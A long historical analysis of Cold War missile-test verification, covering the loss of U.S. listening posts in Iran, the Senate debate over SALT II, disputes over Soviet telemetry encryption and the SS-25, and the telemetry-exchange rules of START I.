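The administration's quickest remedy was to put the antennas on aircraft. NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. spy eyes blinkered by loss of Iran posts* reported in April that officials had acknowledged a plan to fly improved U-2s over friendly territory. That territory was Turkey. From a point near Turkey's eastern border, about 1,700 km from Tyuratam, a U-2 flying at 21 km would first pick up signals from the missile in the earlier example when the missile reached 110 km, about 135 seconds after launch. This is slightly better than coverage from Behshahr, but much worse than from Kabkan.

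A U-2 would also have to be in the air during the launch, while a ground station can listen all day. If Soviet crews delayed a launch, deliberately or not, the aircraft could run low on fuel before the missile flew.

Turkey was willing to help, but only if Moscow did not object. Bülent Ecevit, the prime minister, wanted the two superpowers to agree that "national technical means" included aircraft like the U-2. Meyer (1979) reports in a newspaper column, *The Verification Gap*, that Carter asked for Brezhnev's agreement at the Vienna summit and did not get it. According to Meyer, Soviet ambassadors were meanwhile telling Turkish diplomats around the world that Moscow was adamantly opposed to the flights.

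An ally now wanted to know whether the term covered a spy plane flying from its territory. The 1972 language was vague, so the United States had no text to show the ally.

Washington next proposed the WB-57, a two-seat aircraft it had used for atmospheric research. It expected the plane to attract less attention because it lacked the U-2's history of espionage. Meyer, who calls it the EB-57, gives its altitude as 45,000 feet and describes this as only half the U-2's, but it is closer to two-thirds. The difference also matters less than he suggests, because from the same place the WB-57 would pick up the example missile's telemetry about 11 seconds later than a U-2.

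The political problem was worse. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Turkey to the Department of State* records Ecevit's reply on 19 September 1979 that Turkey's National Security Council had found the WB-57 more troublesome than the U-2, because the WB-57 would be based in Turkey and carry a Turkish crew member. Ecevit also reported that a senior Soviet official, Shitikov, had just told a Turkish parliamentary delegation in Moscow of "rigid Soviet opposition" to U-2 flights.

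The American ambassador, Ronald Spiers, told Ecevit that Moscow could not openly approve the flights but was unlikely to cause trouble over them, and that in earlier talks the Soviets had not treated such systems as unlawful. Ecevit said the Turkish impression was precisely the opposite, and Spiers concluded that they were "back to square one". Ecevit had more reason to be careful, because Turkey bordered the Soviet Union and would face the consequences if Spiers was wrong.

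Paul Henze, who forwarded the telegram to Brzezinski, saw "severe bad faith" in the Soviet behaviour. He asked why Moscow, if it really wanted the treaty, was intimidating the country whose cooperation might help get it ratified. But the Soviet Union, which had shot down a U-2 over its territory in 1960, could have wanted SALT II and still objected to spy planes along its border. It had accepted a ban on interfering with American monitoring, but it had never promised to help the United States find new places to monitor from.

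Ecevit suggested improving the existing ground stations in Turkey instead. Spiers replied that the two governments were already discussing this but it would not solve the problem because the stations could not pick up the required signals. Censors removed his description of the signals. Meyer said terrain blocked the line of sight to the launch phase, but the Earth's curvature alone would have blocked it. Even a station on a 3 km mountain near the eastern border would not receive the example missile's signals until it reached an altitude of 178 km, nearly three minutes into the flight.

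The remaining option was a satellite. Meyer cites Turner's testimony that the United States could not put a suitable one into orbit until 1984, which probably explains the date in the estimates of full recovery. It is not obvious why the existing RHYOLITE satellites were not suitable, since they could reportedly pick up signals from missiles even on their pads. Perhaps they were too few, or not sensitive enough for some of the signals. Some officials thought Turner had contributed to the delay. According to Burt, he had reportedly vetoed earlier proposals to fund satellites to replace the Iranian posts.

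By late September 1979, the United States had been without the posts for more than seven months and had no agreed replacement in Turkey. Brown had not said in April which programmes his one-year estimate relied on. If they included flights from Turkey, as the timing suggests, the estimate was already in serious doubt.

### What counted as "verifiable" in the Senate

Ratification required two-thirds of the Senate, so a minority of doubters could block the treaty. In late April The Press (1979) quoted a senator who had told television interviewers that the Senate was "not going to buy an unverifiable treaty". Joseph Biden, a Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, predicted in July that verification would be "the cutting issue".

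John Glenn, a Democrat from Ohio, was the most important doubter. He wanted to vote for the treaty and had spent hundreds of hours on verification. Colleagues trusted his technical judgment because he had been an astronaut. Time reports that he believed the loss of the Iranian posts had left the United States unable to monitor Soviet missile tests sufficiently. Brown had testified that the Soviet Union could not develop and deploy a new ICBM without the United States detecting it. Glenn thought this testimony understated the importance of telemetry, which analysts had told him was "key".

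The two men were partly talking about different things. Photographs, radar and spies could help detect a new ICBM, and Brown claimed that the United States learned of every one while it was still on the drawing board. But the treaty permitted modified versions of old missiles, and a drawing-board design would not necessarily show whether the finished missile stayed within the 5 per cent limits.

Glenn considered attaching three reservations to the Senate's approval:

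1. The Senate would urge Moscow not to encrypt any telemetry.
2. The administration would have to tell Congress whenever it complained of possible Soviet cheating to the Standing Consultative Commission.
3. Moscow would have to give advance notice of all its ICBM tests.

The first would have had no legal force, and the second concerned only Washington. The third would have done the most to make up for the loss in Iran, because with enough warning the Pentagon could have moved ships and aircraft into position. SALT II already required notice of some launches, but it exempted single launches that stayed within a country's own territory, as tests from Tyuratam to Kamchatka did. State Department aides expected Moscow to refuse, and because this reservation would have bound the Soviet Union, it would probably have reopened the negotiations.

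The administration responded by defining verification in terms of strategic consequences. Malcolm Toon, the ambassador in Moscow, had withheld his support for the treaty after the summit because of the lost posts. In *The SALT II Treaty* (1979), the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's record of its summer hearings, he explains that briefings in Washington changed his mind. He was now satisfied that no "militarily significant" violation, meaning one that could affect the strategic balance, could escape detection. Meyer claimed that Toon's support also depended on assurances about a replacement in Turkey, and predicted that Toon might withdraw that support.

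Turner gave his own conclusion in a letter dated 1 August, which the committee's chairman, Frank Church, read aloud the next day. Turner wrote that American intelligence would be able to monitor most provisions well enough to be confident that the Soviets could not "gain a substantial strategic advantage through cheating". For the few others, he expected Moscow to decide that the risks of cheating outweighed the gains.

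Turner's standard is easier to meet than Glenn's. If the Soviet Union deployed a modified missile with a throw-weight 9 per cent above the old one's, it would break the treaty, but it would be unlikely to change the outcome of a war or give Moscow much political leverage. The United States could miss that violation and still meet Turner's standard, but not Glenn's, which was to know that the Soviets were "living up to" the agreement. An American official in *The Key SALT Issue*, a press article on the verification debate, set a still stricter standard, calling for a treaty that the Soviets "cannot exploit at any level".

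Turner's standard makes more sense as a test of national security. No monitoring system can catch every small violation, and the alternative was no treaty, which would have let the Soviet Union legally make the missile as heavy as it liked. But Glenn also had a point. The United States had negotiated the 5 per cent rule because it considered such changes important, so it was odd to then reassure senators that breaking the rule would not matter much. Small undetected violations can also add up across many missiles.

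John McCloy, who had coordinated American arms-control work under Kennedy, defended the treaty to the senators on different grounds. He argued that it would improve intelligence collection, some of which depended on a degree of Soviet cooperation. The ban on interference supports his argument. But he admitted that he was not up to date, and he overstated the case when he suggested that the Soviets would not allow American overflights without SALT II. American satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1960, twelve years before any such agreement.

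The treaty faced objections besides verification, so solving the telemetry problem would not have satisfied every critic. Alexander Haig, who had just retired as NATO's commander in Europe, testified on 2 August that the Senate should hold off on ratification. In his opening statement he spoke of American military spending, the nuclear balance in Europe and unspecified flaws in the treaty, but did not mention Iran.

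The autumn was worse for the treaty's supporters. American intelligence reported a Soviet combat brigade in Cuba, and Meyer wrote that the slow detection of the troops had raised new doubts about verification. The inference is shaky, since finding soldiers on an island and measuring a missile in flight require quite different sensors. Ecevit's refusal followed. In October the Senate Intelligence Committee gave its fairly favourable ratings, which included the warning about changes in Soviet practice. After the invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked for the delay that ended the debate, and the full Senate never voted on the treaty.

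## Did Soviet encryption after 1979 break the rule?

Although the Senate never voted on SALT II, both governments kept arguing about the encryption rule until 1986. The Reagan administration said that Soviet encryption broke the rule, above all in tests of a new missile, the SS-25. The Soviet government said that the treaty allowed its encryption.

### Obligations under an unratified treaty

Under international law, a country that has signed but not ratified a treaty need only avoid acts that would "defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty. This duty ends once the country makes clear that it won't ratify. According to a fact sheet published by the Reagan Library (1984), the United States made this clear in 1981. After that, the two sides had only political commitments. The United States promised not to undercut SALT II as long as the Soviet Union did the same, and the Soviet Union said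 it would abide by the treaty's provisions.

The fact sheet charges that Soviet encryption violated a legal obligation before 1981 and a political commitment after 1981. The White House's secret directive of February 1985, *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements*, dates the political commitment from 1982, when Reagan adopted the no-undercut policy. Neither covers 1981, when Soviet encryption reportedly rose sharply, so the biggest change may have come when Moscow had no clear obligation to avoid it.

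The claim that Moscow broke the law before 1981 is hard to support for another reason. Washington had to show that encryption defeated the purpose of the whole treaty, yet satellites could check the main numerical limits without telemetry. The claim that Moscow broke a political commitment is easier to support, because the encryption rule was one of the provisions Moscow had said it would follow.

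At least one Soviet official cited the treaty's unratified status as a defence. *Soviet test coding stymies U.S. monitoring efforts*, a Washington Times article (Gertz 1985), describes a secret 1984 American report on exchanges in the Standing Consultative Commission. When the Americans asked why the Soviet Union had concealed data from an SS-25 test, a Soviet commissioner denied that it had. He added that the two sides "have no strict obligations to act in accordance" with the treaty. He was right about the law after 1981, but his government also claimed to be complying in full.

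The American position was awkward too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984), a detailed review by a group that lobbied for arms control, calls it "a tricky business" to accuse another country of violating a treaty you have refused to ratify.

### More encryption on new missiles

The Federation reports that the Soviet Union had been encrypting significant portions of its telemetry from ICBM and SLBM tests since 1981. It names three new missiles: the SS-24, an ICBM with MIRVs; the SS-25, a mobile single-warhead ICBM; and the SS-N-20, an SLBM with MIRVs. The Washington Post also dates a sharp rise in encryption to around 1981.

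The SS-24 first flew in October 1982 and the SS-25 in February 1983, so neither can explain a rise in encryption in 1981. Either the SS-N-20 accounts for it or Soviet engineers were also encrypting more on older missiles. The American government gave yet another date. In *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements*, a secret White House directive of 14 January 1984, Reagan judged that a "continued high degree of encryption" since 1979 had impeded verification.

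Ralph Earle, the former SALT II negotiator, blamed Washington for the increase. The Washington Post reports his "subjective view" that Moscow raised encryption when the United States made clear that it would not ratify the treaty, only refrain from undercutting it. This fits a rise in 1981 well but does not explain a high level in 1979, when Carter was still trying to get the treaty through the Senate. The arrival of a new generation of missiles, with new secrets to protect, could also explain much of the increase. Earle may have been inclined to believe that the rule he helped negotiate would have worked if the Senate had approved it.

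Even if he was right about Moscow's motive, that would not excuse encryption that continued after Moscow had said it would follow the treaty. But it does suggest that ratification might have led to some restraint.

The Federation of American Scientists cites reports that the Soviet Union encrypted between 30 and 98 per cent of its telemetry. The Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT* (1984), which argued for a tougher American response, puts the figure at more than 90 per cent for the SS-25. Officials told the Washington Post that encryption was most extensive on that missile.

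These percentages reveal little without knowing which channels were encrypted. On a missile with 50 channels, encrypting 90 per cent leaves five in clear. An analyst can still do most of the calculations that the treaty requires if those five carry acceleration, chamber pressure, tank level and the orientation of the post-boost vehicle, but almost none if they carry battery voltages and heater settings. A country could also hide all the measurements he needs by encrypting just 10 per cent of the channels.

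The United States encrypted telemetry as well. According to the Federation, it did so on some shorter-range missiles, a single-warhead ICBM and tests of a missile-defence radar. It also used recoverable capsules to store data on how ICBM components performed during re-entry. The Soviet Union could have called this a denial of telemetry, though the radio blackout during re-entry gave the Americans a good technical reason for it.

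### What the compliance reports found

Reagan set up a senior group in 1982 to examine Soviet compliance with arms agreements, and Congress then required him to report on it. His first report, sent on 23 January 1984, covered seven issues, including encryption, the SS-25, chemical weapons, nuclear tests and a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. Further reports followed in February and December 1985.

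The administration's findings on the SS-25 became firmer over these two years. The change appears in two White House directives titled *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements*, issued in February and December 1985.

| Charge | January 1984 | February 1985 | December 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption impeded verification | Violation | Violation | Violation, reaffirmed for SS-25 tests |
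| The SS-25 was a second new type of ICBM | Probable violation, on "somewhat ambiguous" evidence | Violation, on "convincing evidence" | Violation, with deployment a further one |
| If the SS-25 was an old type, its re-entry vehicle was too light | Violation, based on one test | Violation | Violation |
| The Soviet Union hid which launcher belonged to the SS-25 | Not raised | Not raised | Violation |

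The administration was sure from the beginning that Soviet encryption broke the rule, but it was unsure whether the missile whose telemetry was encrypted was legal. These positions are consistent, since a country may be certain that it is being denied data without knowing what the data contain.

In December 1985, Washington added a charge that the Soviets were hiding the association between missiles and their launchers during tests. This charge had a firmer basis in the text than the encryption charge because SALT II specifically barred such concealment, so Washington did not need to prove that a particular telemetry channel mattered. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Honor Terms of SALT II Pact After It Expires* reports that Reagan said this concealment made it harder to know whether a type of missile complied with the treaty.

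In October 1984 Reagan had also sent Congress a report by an outside advisory committee, after holding it for ten months and without formally endorsing it. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research and lobbying group, dismissed its findings as "largely stale claims", according to Time's *A report on arms infractions*. Time attributed the administration's discomfort to the election campaign, when Reagan had adopted a more conciliatory tone towards Moscow. The administration evidently considered politics in deciding how to publicise accusations, which is a reason to look closely at the evidence for them.

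According to the December directive, the Soviet government continued to claim "complete" compliance. The Washington Post reports that the government's specific defence was that its encryption was within the range the treaty permitted. An outsider could not test this defence without reading the encrypted channels.

### The SS-25 and a forgotten missile

Moscow told Washington that the SS-24 was the one new type of ICBM that SALT II allowed it. When the SS-25 flew four months later from Plesetsk, in northern Russia, Moscow gave no formal explanation, but when the Americans asked, it said the missile was a permitted modernisation of the SS-13.

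The SS-13 was an obscure choice for comparison with the SS-25. The Soviet Union first tested it in 1965 and deployed only 60, because of trouble with its guidance and its solid-fuel motor. But like the SS-25, it had three stages and used solid fuel, so the comparison depended on size and weight, for which the treaty allowed a margin of 5 per cent.

The Federation of American Scientists thinks Soviet negotiators may have planned for this. After agreeing on the margin, they suddenly proposed applying it only to increases in size, which would have allowed unlimited development of smaller missiles. American analysts at the time suspected Moscow wanted a loophole for another new ICBM. The United States got the margin applied to decreases as well, but it did not list which old missiles the Soviet Union could modernise. A list would have prevented much of the later dispute.

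In early 1983, officials said privately that the SS-25 differed substantially from the SS-13. On 23 March, after an interagency review, Reagan was more cautious, saying it was difficult to have "hard and fast evidence" of a violation. Such evidence was hard to get partly because the United States had never obtained complete data on the SS-13's launch-weight or throw-weight, and partly because the American surveillance ships near the impact area were reportedly not operating during at least one early SS-25 test.

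By 1986 the American position was much firmer. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the US agency responsible for these agreements, said the SS-25's throw-weight was 50 per cent greater than the SS-13's. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet general staff, replied that the Americans had underestimated the older SS-13 and overestimated the newer SS-25. The Washington Post reports that he cited technicalities that the United States rejected.

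To see what his claim requires, suppose that the SS-25 was just within the limit, with a throw-weight 5 per cent above the SS-13's. The Americans thought the ratio of the two weights was 1.50 when it was really 1.05, so they had overstated it by a factor of

$$\frac{1.50}{1.05} \approx 1.43$$

If the two estimates contributed equally to this error, the American figure for the SS-13 was about 16 per cent too low and the figure for the SS-25 about 20 per cent too high.

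These are large errors, but the SS-13 data were poor. If the standard error was 20 per cent for the SS-13 and 10 per cent for the SS-25, and the errors were independent, the ratio would have a standard error of about 22 per cent. An overstatement this large would then occur by chance very roughly one time in twenty. On these invented figures, Akhromeyev was probably wrong. His case would be stronger if the analysts had made a single mistaken assumption about the SS-13's payload, as Soviet officials alleged.

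The February 1985 directive attributes its firmer finding to two years of SS-25 testing. Those tests would have improved the estimate for the SS-25, but they could not correct a mistake about the SS-13. That may not have mattered if the difference between the two missiles was as large as 50 per cent, but Moscow could still fairly object that the SS-13 estimate was a weak baseline.

The 1991 START I treaty later provided for declared throw-weights. Declared figures for both missiles could settle whether the SS-25 exceeded the margin, if they used the same definition and described the missiles as they were in the mid-1980s. They would be a weaker test of the encryption charge, which depends on what American analysts could determine at the time. START I also relaxed the standard. Rowny, the general who had opposed SALT II, recalls in his U.S. Army Corps of Engineers interview that it let throw-weight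 rise by 21 per cent before a missile counted as new. An increase of 50 per cent would still have exceeded that limit.

Washington also argued that even if the SS-25 counted as an old type, it violated the half-weight rule, which required its re-entry vehicle to make up at least 50 per cent of its throw-weight. American estimates reportedly ranged from 40 to 50 per cent. Soviet officials said the figure was above 50 and implied that the tests had used a lighter instrument package in place of the re-entry vehicle.

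This reply was plausible, since engineers often fly instruments in place of a warhead. But the treaty limited testing as well as deployment, so the substitution probably would not have made the test legal. Some American officials thought Moscow might instead argue that the rule did not apply, because the SS-13 had no device for aiming its re-entry vehicle. A looser rule covered such missiles. The Soviet Union did not pursue this argument, perhaps because it would have drawn attention to a major difference between the two missiles.

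The administration also had a third suspicion, and its February 1985 directive ordered a study of whether the SS-25 was consistent with the ban on the SS-16, another three-stage solid-fuel ICBM. The study suggests that Washington was still unsure which missile the SS-25 was derived from, even though it was confident that the SS-25 was illegal.

The military stakes were modest. The Federation argues that a re-entry vehicle making up 40 to 50 per cent of throw-weight left too little room for a second warhead. At 45 per cent, two would take up 90 per cent of the throw-weight, leaving only 10 per cent for the guidance system, the release mechanism and its fuel. Many American analysts also favoured a shift to mobile missiles with one warhead, because these were harder to destroy in a first strike and less threatening than missiles with many. The United States was planning a similar missile, nicknamed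 Midgetman, in addition to the MX, its permitted new type. This plan broke no rule as long as Midgetman had not flown.

### Applying the rule to the tests

The rule forbade "deliberate denial" of telemetry whenever it impeded verification. The encryption was almost certainly deliberate in the ordinary sense, since Soviet engineers chose which channels to encrypt and continued after American diplomats had complained. Its purpose is less certain. The Federation of American Scientists thinks the Soviet Union may have been protecting data on accuracy, since new missiles might have to hit better-protected American ones.

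On the American reading of "deliberate", encryption could break the rule even if the motive was secrecy. Once Washington had complained, Moscow also knew that its encryption was causing a dispute about treaty limits, whatever its original purpose.

The treaty itself gives encryption as an example of denial, so this part of the charge is also easy to establish. It would have been harder if the Soviet Union had relied on other methods. The Federation mentions American concern that the Soviet Union was using capsules or highly directed signals, which a listener far from the intended receiver might miss. In February 1985 the White House ordered an urgent study of the wider "denial of data required for monitoring agreements".

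The Heritage Foundation also reported that the Soviet Union had begun jamming the satellites that monitored its tests. If true, this would have violated the separate ban on interfering with national technical means. But the declassified findings of the two 1985 directives do not include jamming, so the claim needs more support than the unnamed officials the Foundation cites.

The disagreement was mainly about whether the encryption impeded verification. Two diplomatic exchanges from 1979 help the American case. According to the Federation, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, accepted a note from Vance saying that SALT should ban encryption that impeded verification, "as indeed it did on July 29 and December 21", the dates of the two SS-18 tests that had alarmed Washington. The Carter administration also reported that the Soviet side said at the Vienna summit that "there must be no encryption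 of information involving parameters covered by the Treaty".

The Vienna statement, if reported accurately, was broader than the treaty. It plainly covered throw-weight, so encrypting throw-weight data would have gone against it even if the Americans could work out the throw-weight by other means. However, the Soviets could have accepted the note without agreeing with it, and the Federation says they refused to acknowledge directly that such encryption would break the treaty. Senate staff who studied the statement concluded that there were still "no agreed criteria" for deciding when a denial of telemetry could impede verification.

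An obvious objection to the American charge is that Washington's own findings undermine it. The administration said it had "convincing evidence" that the SS-25 was illegal and later quantified the difference in throw-weight. If it could reach these findings despite the encryption, verification seems to have worked. The Federation gives this view some support by calling telemetry a "secondary, redundant" source alongside satellites, ships and aircraft.

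The secret report that Gertz describes says almost the opposite, that for the SS-24, SS-25 and SS-N-20 there were no "alternative, normally available sources of data". Both claims are too sweeping. The Federation itself accepts that telemetry was important for measuring throw-weight. But other sources were good enough to count missiles, and Washington eventually reached a firm conclusion about the SS-25, so it must have had some useful evidence. The word "normally" also allows for an occasional good recording.

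The best reply to the objection is that "impedes" covers making verification slower or less certain. Reagan's first finding on the weight of the re-entry vehicle rested on the one test for which data were available. Suppose the vehicle made up 45 per cent of the throw-weight, below the 50 per cent minimum. If unencrypted telemetry measured this share with a standard error of 2 percentage points, the missile would have less than a 1 per cent chance of appearing to meet the minimum. If encryption raised the error to 8 points, the chance would be about 27 per cent.

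Readable telemetry from more tests would also have helped to check the Soviet claim about instruments. If it had shown that later flights carried a heavier re-entry vehicle, the claim would have looked credible. By encrypting the telemetry, the Soviet Union withheld evidence that could have supported its defence. This doesn't prove that it was hiding a violation, because readable data would also have exposed other details of the missile.

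Delay in finding a violation also matters because it leaves little time to stop a missile before it enters service. The SS-25 first flew in February 1983, but Washington did not call it a definite violation until February 1985, and the Soviet Union began deploying it that year.

Encryption caused only part of the uncertainty, though. It did not affect the old data on the SS-13 or stop the American ships from operating. If the SS-13 estimate has an error of 20 per cent, tripling the error on the SS-25 from 5 to 15 per cent raises the combined error only from about 21 to 25 per cent. Encryption therefore impeded the comparison with the SS-13 only slightly. It had a much greater effect on checks of the rule about the re-entry vehicle's share of throw-weight, which required no data on the older missile.

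That rule is the strongest basis for the American charge. Even the Federation of American Scientists, which thought the evidence on the SS-25 inconclusive and the affair overblown, concluded that the United States was "probably justified" in saying that Moscow had violated the encryption restriction. It added that the Soviets might disagree.

### What Moscow asked in Geneva

The Standing Consultative Commission was the natural place to settle the question. The Federation reports that Reagan administration officials hesitated for months to use it because they feared a complaint would lend legitimacy to a treaty they disliked. They raised encryption in the commission and through diplomatic channels in 1983, and serious discussion began only late that year.

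The Soviet delegation replied that its encryption had not impeded verification. According to the Federation's official sources, it also offered to discuss the subject if the United States would indicate which telemetry channels it needed. The Americans answered that the Soviets already knew which channels and that further discussion was unnecessary.

The secret report, as Gertz summarises it, describes a slightly different exchange, in which a Soviet official asked the United States what information it could not pick up. The United States declined to say because the answer would have revealed the limits of its collection systems.

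Both accounts are second-hand and may describe the same conversation. But one comes from a group critical of the administration and the other from a newspaper article sympathetic to the administration's complaint. Since both say that Moscow asked for specifics and Washington refused, that claim is fairly credible.

The two versions differ in what the United States would reveal by answering. Naming the channels it needs would show how its analysts calculate throw-weight, while naming the channels it can't read would show what its antennas and codebreakers can do. A government might reasonably answer the first question and refuse the second. The reasons given for refusing also differ. The claim that the Soviets already knew the answer suggests there was little left to protect, while the secret report's reason assumes there was a lot.

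The Federation recommended naming the channels. It argued that if the Soviet Union was already encrypting them, it clearly knew they were important, so the United States would lose nothing by confirming this. The argument holds for channels that Soviet engineers had encrypted specifically to frustrate verification. But if they had encrypted nearly everything, the encryption would not show which channels they thought the Americans used, and an American list would give them new information.

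Washington could have asked to be able to measure physical quantities, such as each missile's acceleration, thrust and change in mass, instead of asking for telemetry channels. Soviet engineers could then have decided how to make this possible. Any competent rocket engineer would know that these quantities determine throw-weight, so the request would have revealed little about American interception. A listener would also have needed calibrations and some assurance that the signal was genuine, but the request would still have tested whether the Soviet offer to talk was serious.

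Moscow may have asked its question to seek a compromise or to collect intelligence. The United States warned that encryption was a "serious obstacle" to any new arms agreement, but it did not say how much the Soviets would have to reduce it.

The two governments could still settle other disputes. The White House directive of December 1985 notes that they had signed a common understanding in June on one kind of missile-defence testing, which might prevent future complaints if both sides observed it.

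### The end of the SALT limits

In June 1985 Reagan decided to keep observing the limits for the time being, and to dismantle a missile submarine to stay within them. In a statement published by the Reagan Library (1985), he also warned that the United States could not accept a "double standard that amounts to unilateral treaty compliance". Moscow still objected, and the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords* quotes an official Soviet statement accusing the United States of gradually "crawling" out of the treaty.

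The treaty would have expired on 31 December 1985 even if both countries had ratified it. The following spring, according to an internal White House account in the State Department's published records, Reagan tentatively decided to dismantle two more submarines but give notice that in November the United States would exceed the limit of 1,320. The account says neither Secretary of State George Shultz nor Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger would be happy with this compromise.

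Reagan announced that SALT would no longer determine the size of American forces. The Reagan Library (1986) dates his statement 27 May, a day later than some chronologies do. His reasons included the continuing deployment of the SS-25, encryption "in a manner which impedes verification", the Krasnoyarsk radar, the growth of Soviet forces and the lack of progress in new negotiations. Weinberger said a few days later that the Soviet Union had deployed 72 SS-25s.

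Encryption was only one of Reagan's objections to SALT II, and probably not the decisive one. He called the treaty "fundamentally flawed" because it allowed both sides to build up their forces, an objection that would have applied even if the Soviet Union had encrypted no telemetry. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had about 600 launchers for MIRVed ICBMs when it signed the treaty, which allowed 820. By 1986 it was within a few launchers of that limit. By Reagan's own account, then, Moscow was still keeping to one of the main limits that satellites could check, although his administration accused it of exceeding the overall limit.

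The United States was to cross the limit of 1,320 near the end of 1986 by equipping its 131st B-52 bomber with cruise missiles without retiring anything to compensate. Until then it would technically remain within the treaty, and Reagan said he would take any Soviet corrections into account. In July his administration offered a special session of the Standing Consultative Commission to answer Soviet questions about the decision. According to *Statement by Deputy Press Secretary for Foreign Affairs Djerejian* (1986), the administration expected the Soviet side to address American complaints about compliance there as well.

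## Why did later treaties exchange telemetry, and what remains of that exchange?

The two governments never agreed on how much encryption SALT II allowed. START I, which George Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in Moscow on 31 July 1991, instead required a country testing an ICBM or SLBM to broadcast every measurement it took on board, and allowed encryption only in a few narrow cases. After the test, the country had to give the other side a recording and the information needed to read it.

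New START, which took effect in 2011, reduced the telemetry exchange to a handful of launches a year. The treaty expired in February 2026, and nothing has replaced it.

### What Article X required

START I limited throw-weight and the number of re-entry vehicles on a missile. The American government's commentary on the treaty, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, explains that telemetry helps to check both. Article X (the text is in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *START I Treaty*) imposed these duties for every flight test:

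1. The testing country makes measurements on board and broadcasts all of them. It decides for itself what to measure.
2. It does nothing that "denies full access to telemetric information". The article names encryption, jamming, narrow directional beams and recoverable capsules.
3. It does not send data about the missile's stages or post-boost vehicle through a re-entry vehicle's transmitter.
4. It hands over tapes of everything it broadcast.
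5. It also hands over data for analysing the tapes.

A sixth paragraph allows some exceptions.

Under START I, the United States could object to encryption if it recognised that a signal was encrypted and that no exception applied. It no longer faced Rowny's Catch-22, because it didn't need to know what the channel contained or explain what it had lost.

The other items on the list banned evasions that people had worried about in 1979. Capsules now plainly counted as a form of denial. A joint statement of 29 July 1991 explained that the ban on narrow beams was meant to make missiles radiate their signals in nearly all directions, so that a listening post far to one side could still receive them.

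The biggest remaining gap was that the testing country chose what to measure, so it could comply fully while carrying very few instruments. According to the commentary, it could not avoid supplying a tape by broadcasting nothing, because it had to measure something and broadcast the result. But the better protection was probably that engineers need the data themselves, since a test flight without an accelerometer would teach them little.

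Article IX of START I still banned concealment measures that "impede" verification, such as hiding which launcher a missile came from. But it dropped the word "deliberate", so a country could no longer defend concealment by saying it had some other purpose.

On the day of the joint statement, both sides also made a goodwill pledge, with no legal force, to stop encrypting and jamming telemetry from their tests. The pledge would start 120 days after signature and last a year or until the treaty took effect, whichever came first. Under its terms, it expired about two years before the treaty took effect in December 1994.

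### Supplying the key

A recording of someone else's telemetry is of limited use without the engineers' key and calibrations. The treaty's telemetry protocol, which appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Telemetric Information*, obliged the testing country to supply both for the measurements that mattered most. It had 65 days after the test to do so. (The original deadline was 50.)

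By 1991 both countries were using digital recordings. A digital transmitter groups bits into words and words into frames, and marks each frame with a recognisable pattern. The testing country had to specify how many bits made up a word, how many words made up a frame, how many frames it sent each second, and where each measurement sat within the frame. With that description, an analyst can separate the channels without guessing.

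The testing country had to name the measurements, and explain how to convert them into physical units, only where they were needed to determine three things:

- the acceleration of the stages and the post-boost vehicle
- the times at which they separated
- the times of the commands to release re-entry vehicles, and of the releases themselves

The protocol listed physical quantities and left the testing country to identify the channels that carried them. All the other channels could stay unlabelled. This avoided the Geneva dispute over which channels the United States needed.

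Listing commands and releases separately helped to expose rehearsals, since a command with no release after it would be a warning sign.

The testing country also had to calculate an acceleration profile for the whole powered flight, with at least five values a second and a precision better than 0.1 m/s². If it lacked the measurements for that precision, it had to make the profile as precise as it could. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, another part of the official commentary, adds that a country with no relevant measurements would still have to provide a profile based on engineering estimates.

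This precision is very good for estimating throw-weight. Late in the final stage's burn, a missile might be accelerating at 50 m/s², so an error of 0.1 is only 0.2 per cent. It is much less impressive for weighing a single re-entry vehicle. In the earlier example of a post-boost vehicle, a release raised the acceleration from 2.00 to 2.22 m/s², which implied a re-entry vehicle of about 495 kg. If each reading could be wrong by 0.1, the extremes are

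$$10{,}000\left(\frac{1}{2.10} - \frac{1}{2.12}\right) \approx 45 \text{ kg} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 10{,}000\left(\frac{1}{1.90} - \frac{1}{2.32}\right) \approx 953 \text{ kg}$$

Averaging reduces the error if the errors are random. Ten seconds of data on each side of the release gives 50 values, which cuts an error of 0.1 to about 0.014 and narrows the range to roughly 430 to 560 kg. To narrow it further, an analyst had to go back to the tapes, which contained the original measurements.

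Each country also needed equipment that could play the other's tapes. The two countries demonstrated their equipment to each other in Washington in August 1992 and in Moscow in January 1993. They then agreed to supply and install playback equipment in each other's countries at the supplier's expense. The United States added some related equipment "as a matter of goodwill". If a tape was incomplete or unreadable, the recipient could complain, and the sender then had 30 days to explain or send a better copy.

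The public saw none of this data unless the country that conducted the test released it. The U.S. Department of State's *Releasability of Telemetric Information*, an annex to the protocol, barred the recipient from publishing the tapes or the accompanying data without agreement.

START I also defined a heavy missile numerically, as one with a launch-weight above 106,000 kg or a throw-weight above 4,350 kg. SALT II had used the SS-19 as the threshold without stating its weight, and START I took both figures from Soviet data on that missile. American analysts now had to estimate only the weights of the missile under test, but they also had to trust the Soviet figures or find a way to check them.

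### What each side could still hide

Each country could encrypt telemetry or store it in capsules on up to eleven flight tests a year. No more than four of these could involve any one type of missile that had flown with a post-boost vehicle. A test that used both methods counted as two.

The protocol restricted what a country could hide on those eleven flights. Capsules could store only measurements from a re-entry vehicle during the plasma phase, the radio blackout of re-entry. The American Minuteman II was an exception: it could use capsules throughout its flight, because it had been designed that way and changing it would have been expensive. If the country recovered a capsule's tape, it had to hand over a copy.

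Each country could encrypt telemetry on tests of retired or former types of missile. It could also encrypt on two tests a year of one existing type. It had to announce its choice at least 30 days before the first such test, and it could not switch to another type until it retired that one. Even then it could encrypt only data about the payload at the front of the missile, and only after the payload had separated from the post-boost vehicle or final stage. Data about the stages and the post-boost vehicle had to stay readable on every flight.

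New missiles did not qualify for encryption, because an "existing" type meant one that existed when the treaty took effect. SALT II's rule had worked worst for new missiles. Under START I, a missile like the SS-25 would have had to transmit its telemetry unencrypted on its first test flight, except for data stored in a capsule during re-entry.

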